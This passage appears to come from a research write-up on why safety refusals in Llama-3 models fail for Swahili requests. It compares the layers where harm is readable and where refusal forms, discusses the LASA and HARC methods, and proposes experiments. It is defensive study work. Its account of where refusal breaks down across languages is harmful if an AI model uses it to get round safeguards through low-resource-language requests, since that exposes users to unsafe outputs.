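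LASA's classifier helps in Swahili, which suggests that harm is often readable at the bottleneck, layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, refusal can still change at layer 21, so meaning that forms late is unlikely to be the whole explanation for refusal failures in Swahili. It could still contribute, because refusal starts to form before layer 12. Training the classifier at layers 8 to 12 would show whether harm is already readable there.

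Researchers could test whether a better signal is enough by inserting the same sentence based on a separate detector that runs on an English translation of the request. If the two detectors were equally accurate and refusal improved as much, LASA's benefit would come from the detector's verdict rather than the layer that supplied it. Testing whether refusal itself depends on the wrong layer would require training without the inserted sentence. HARC comes closer to this because it strengthens the harm and refusal signals inside the model. Researchers could apply that training only below the bottleneck in one copy of a model and only above it in another, then compare the copies' harm gaps in languages that were not in either copy's safety training.
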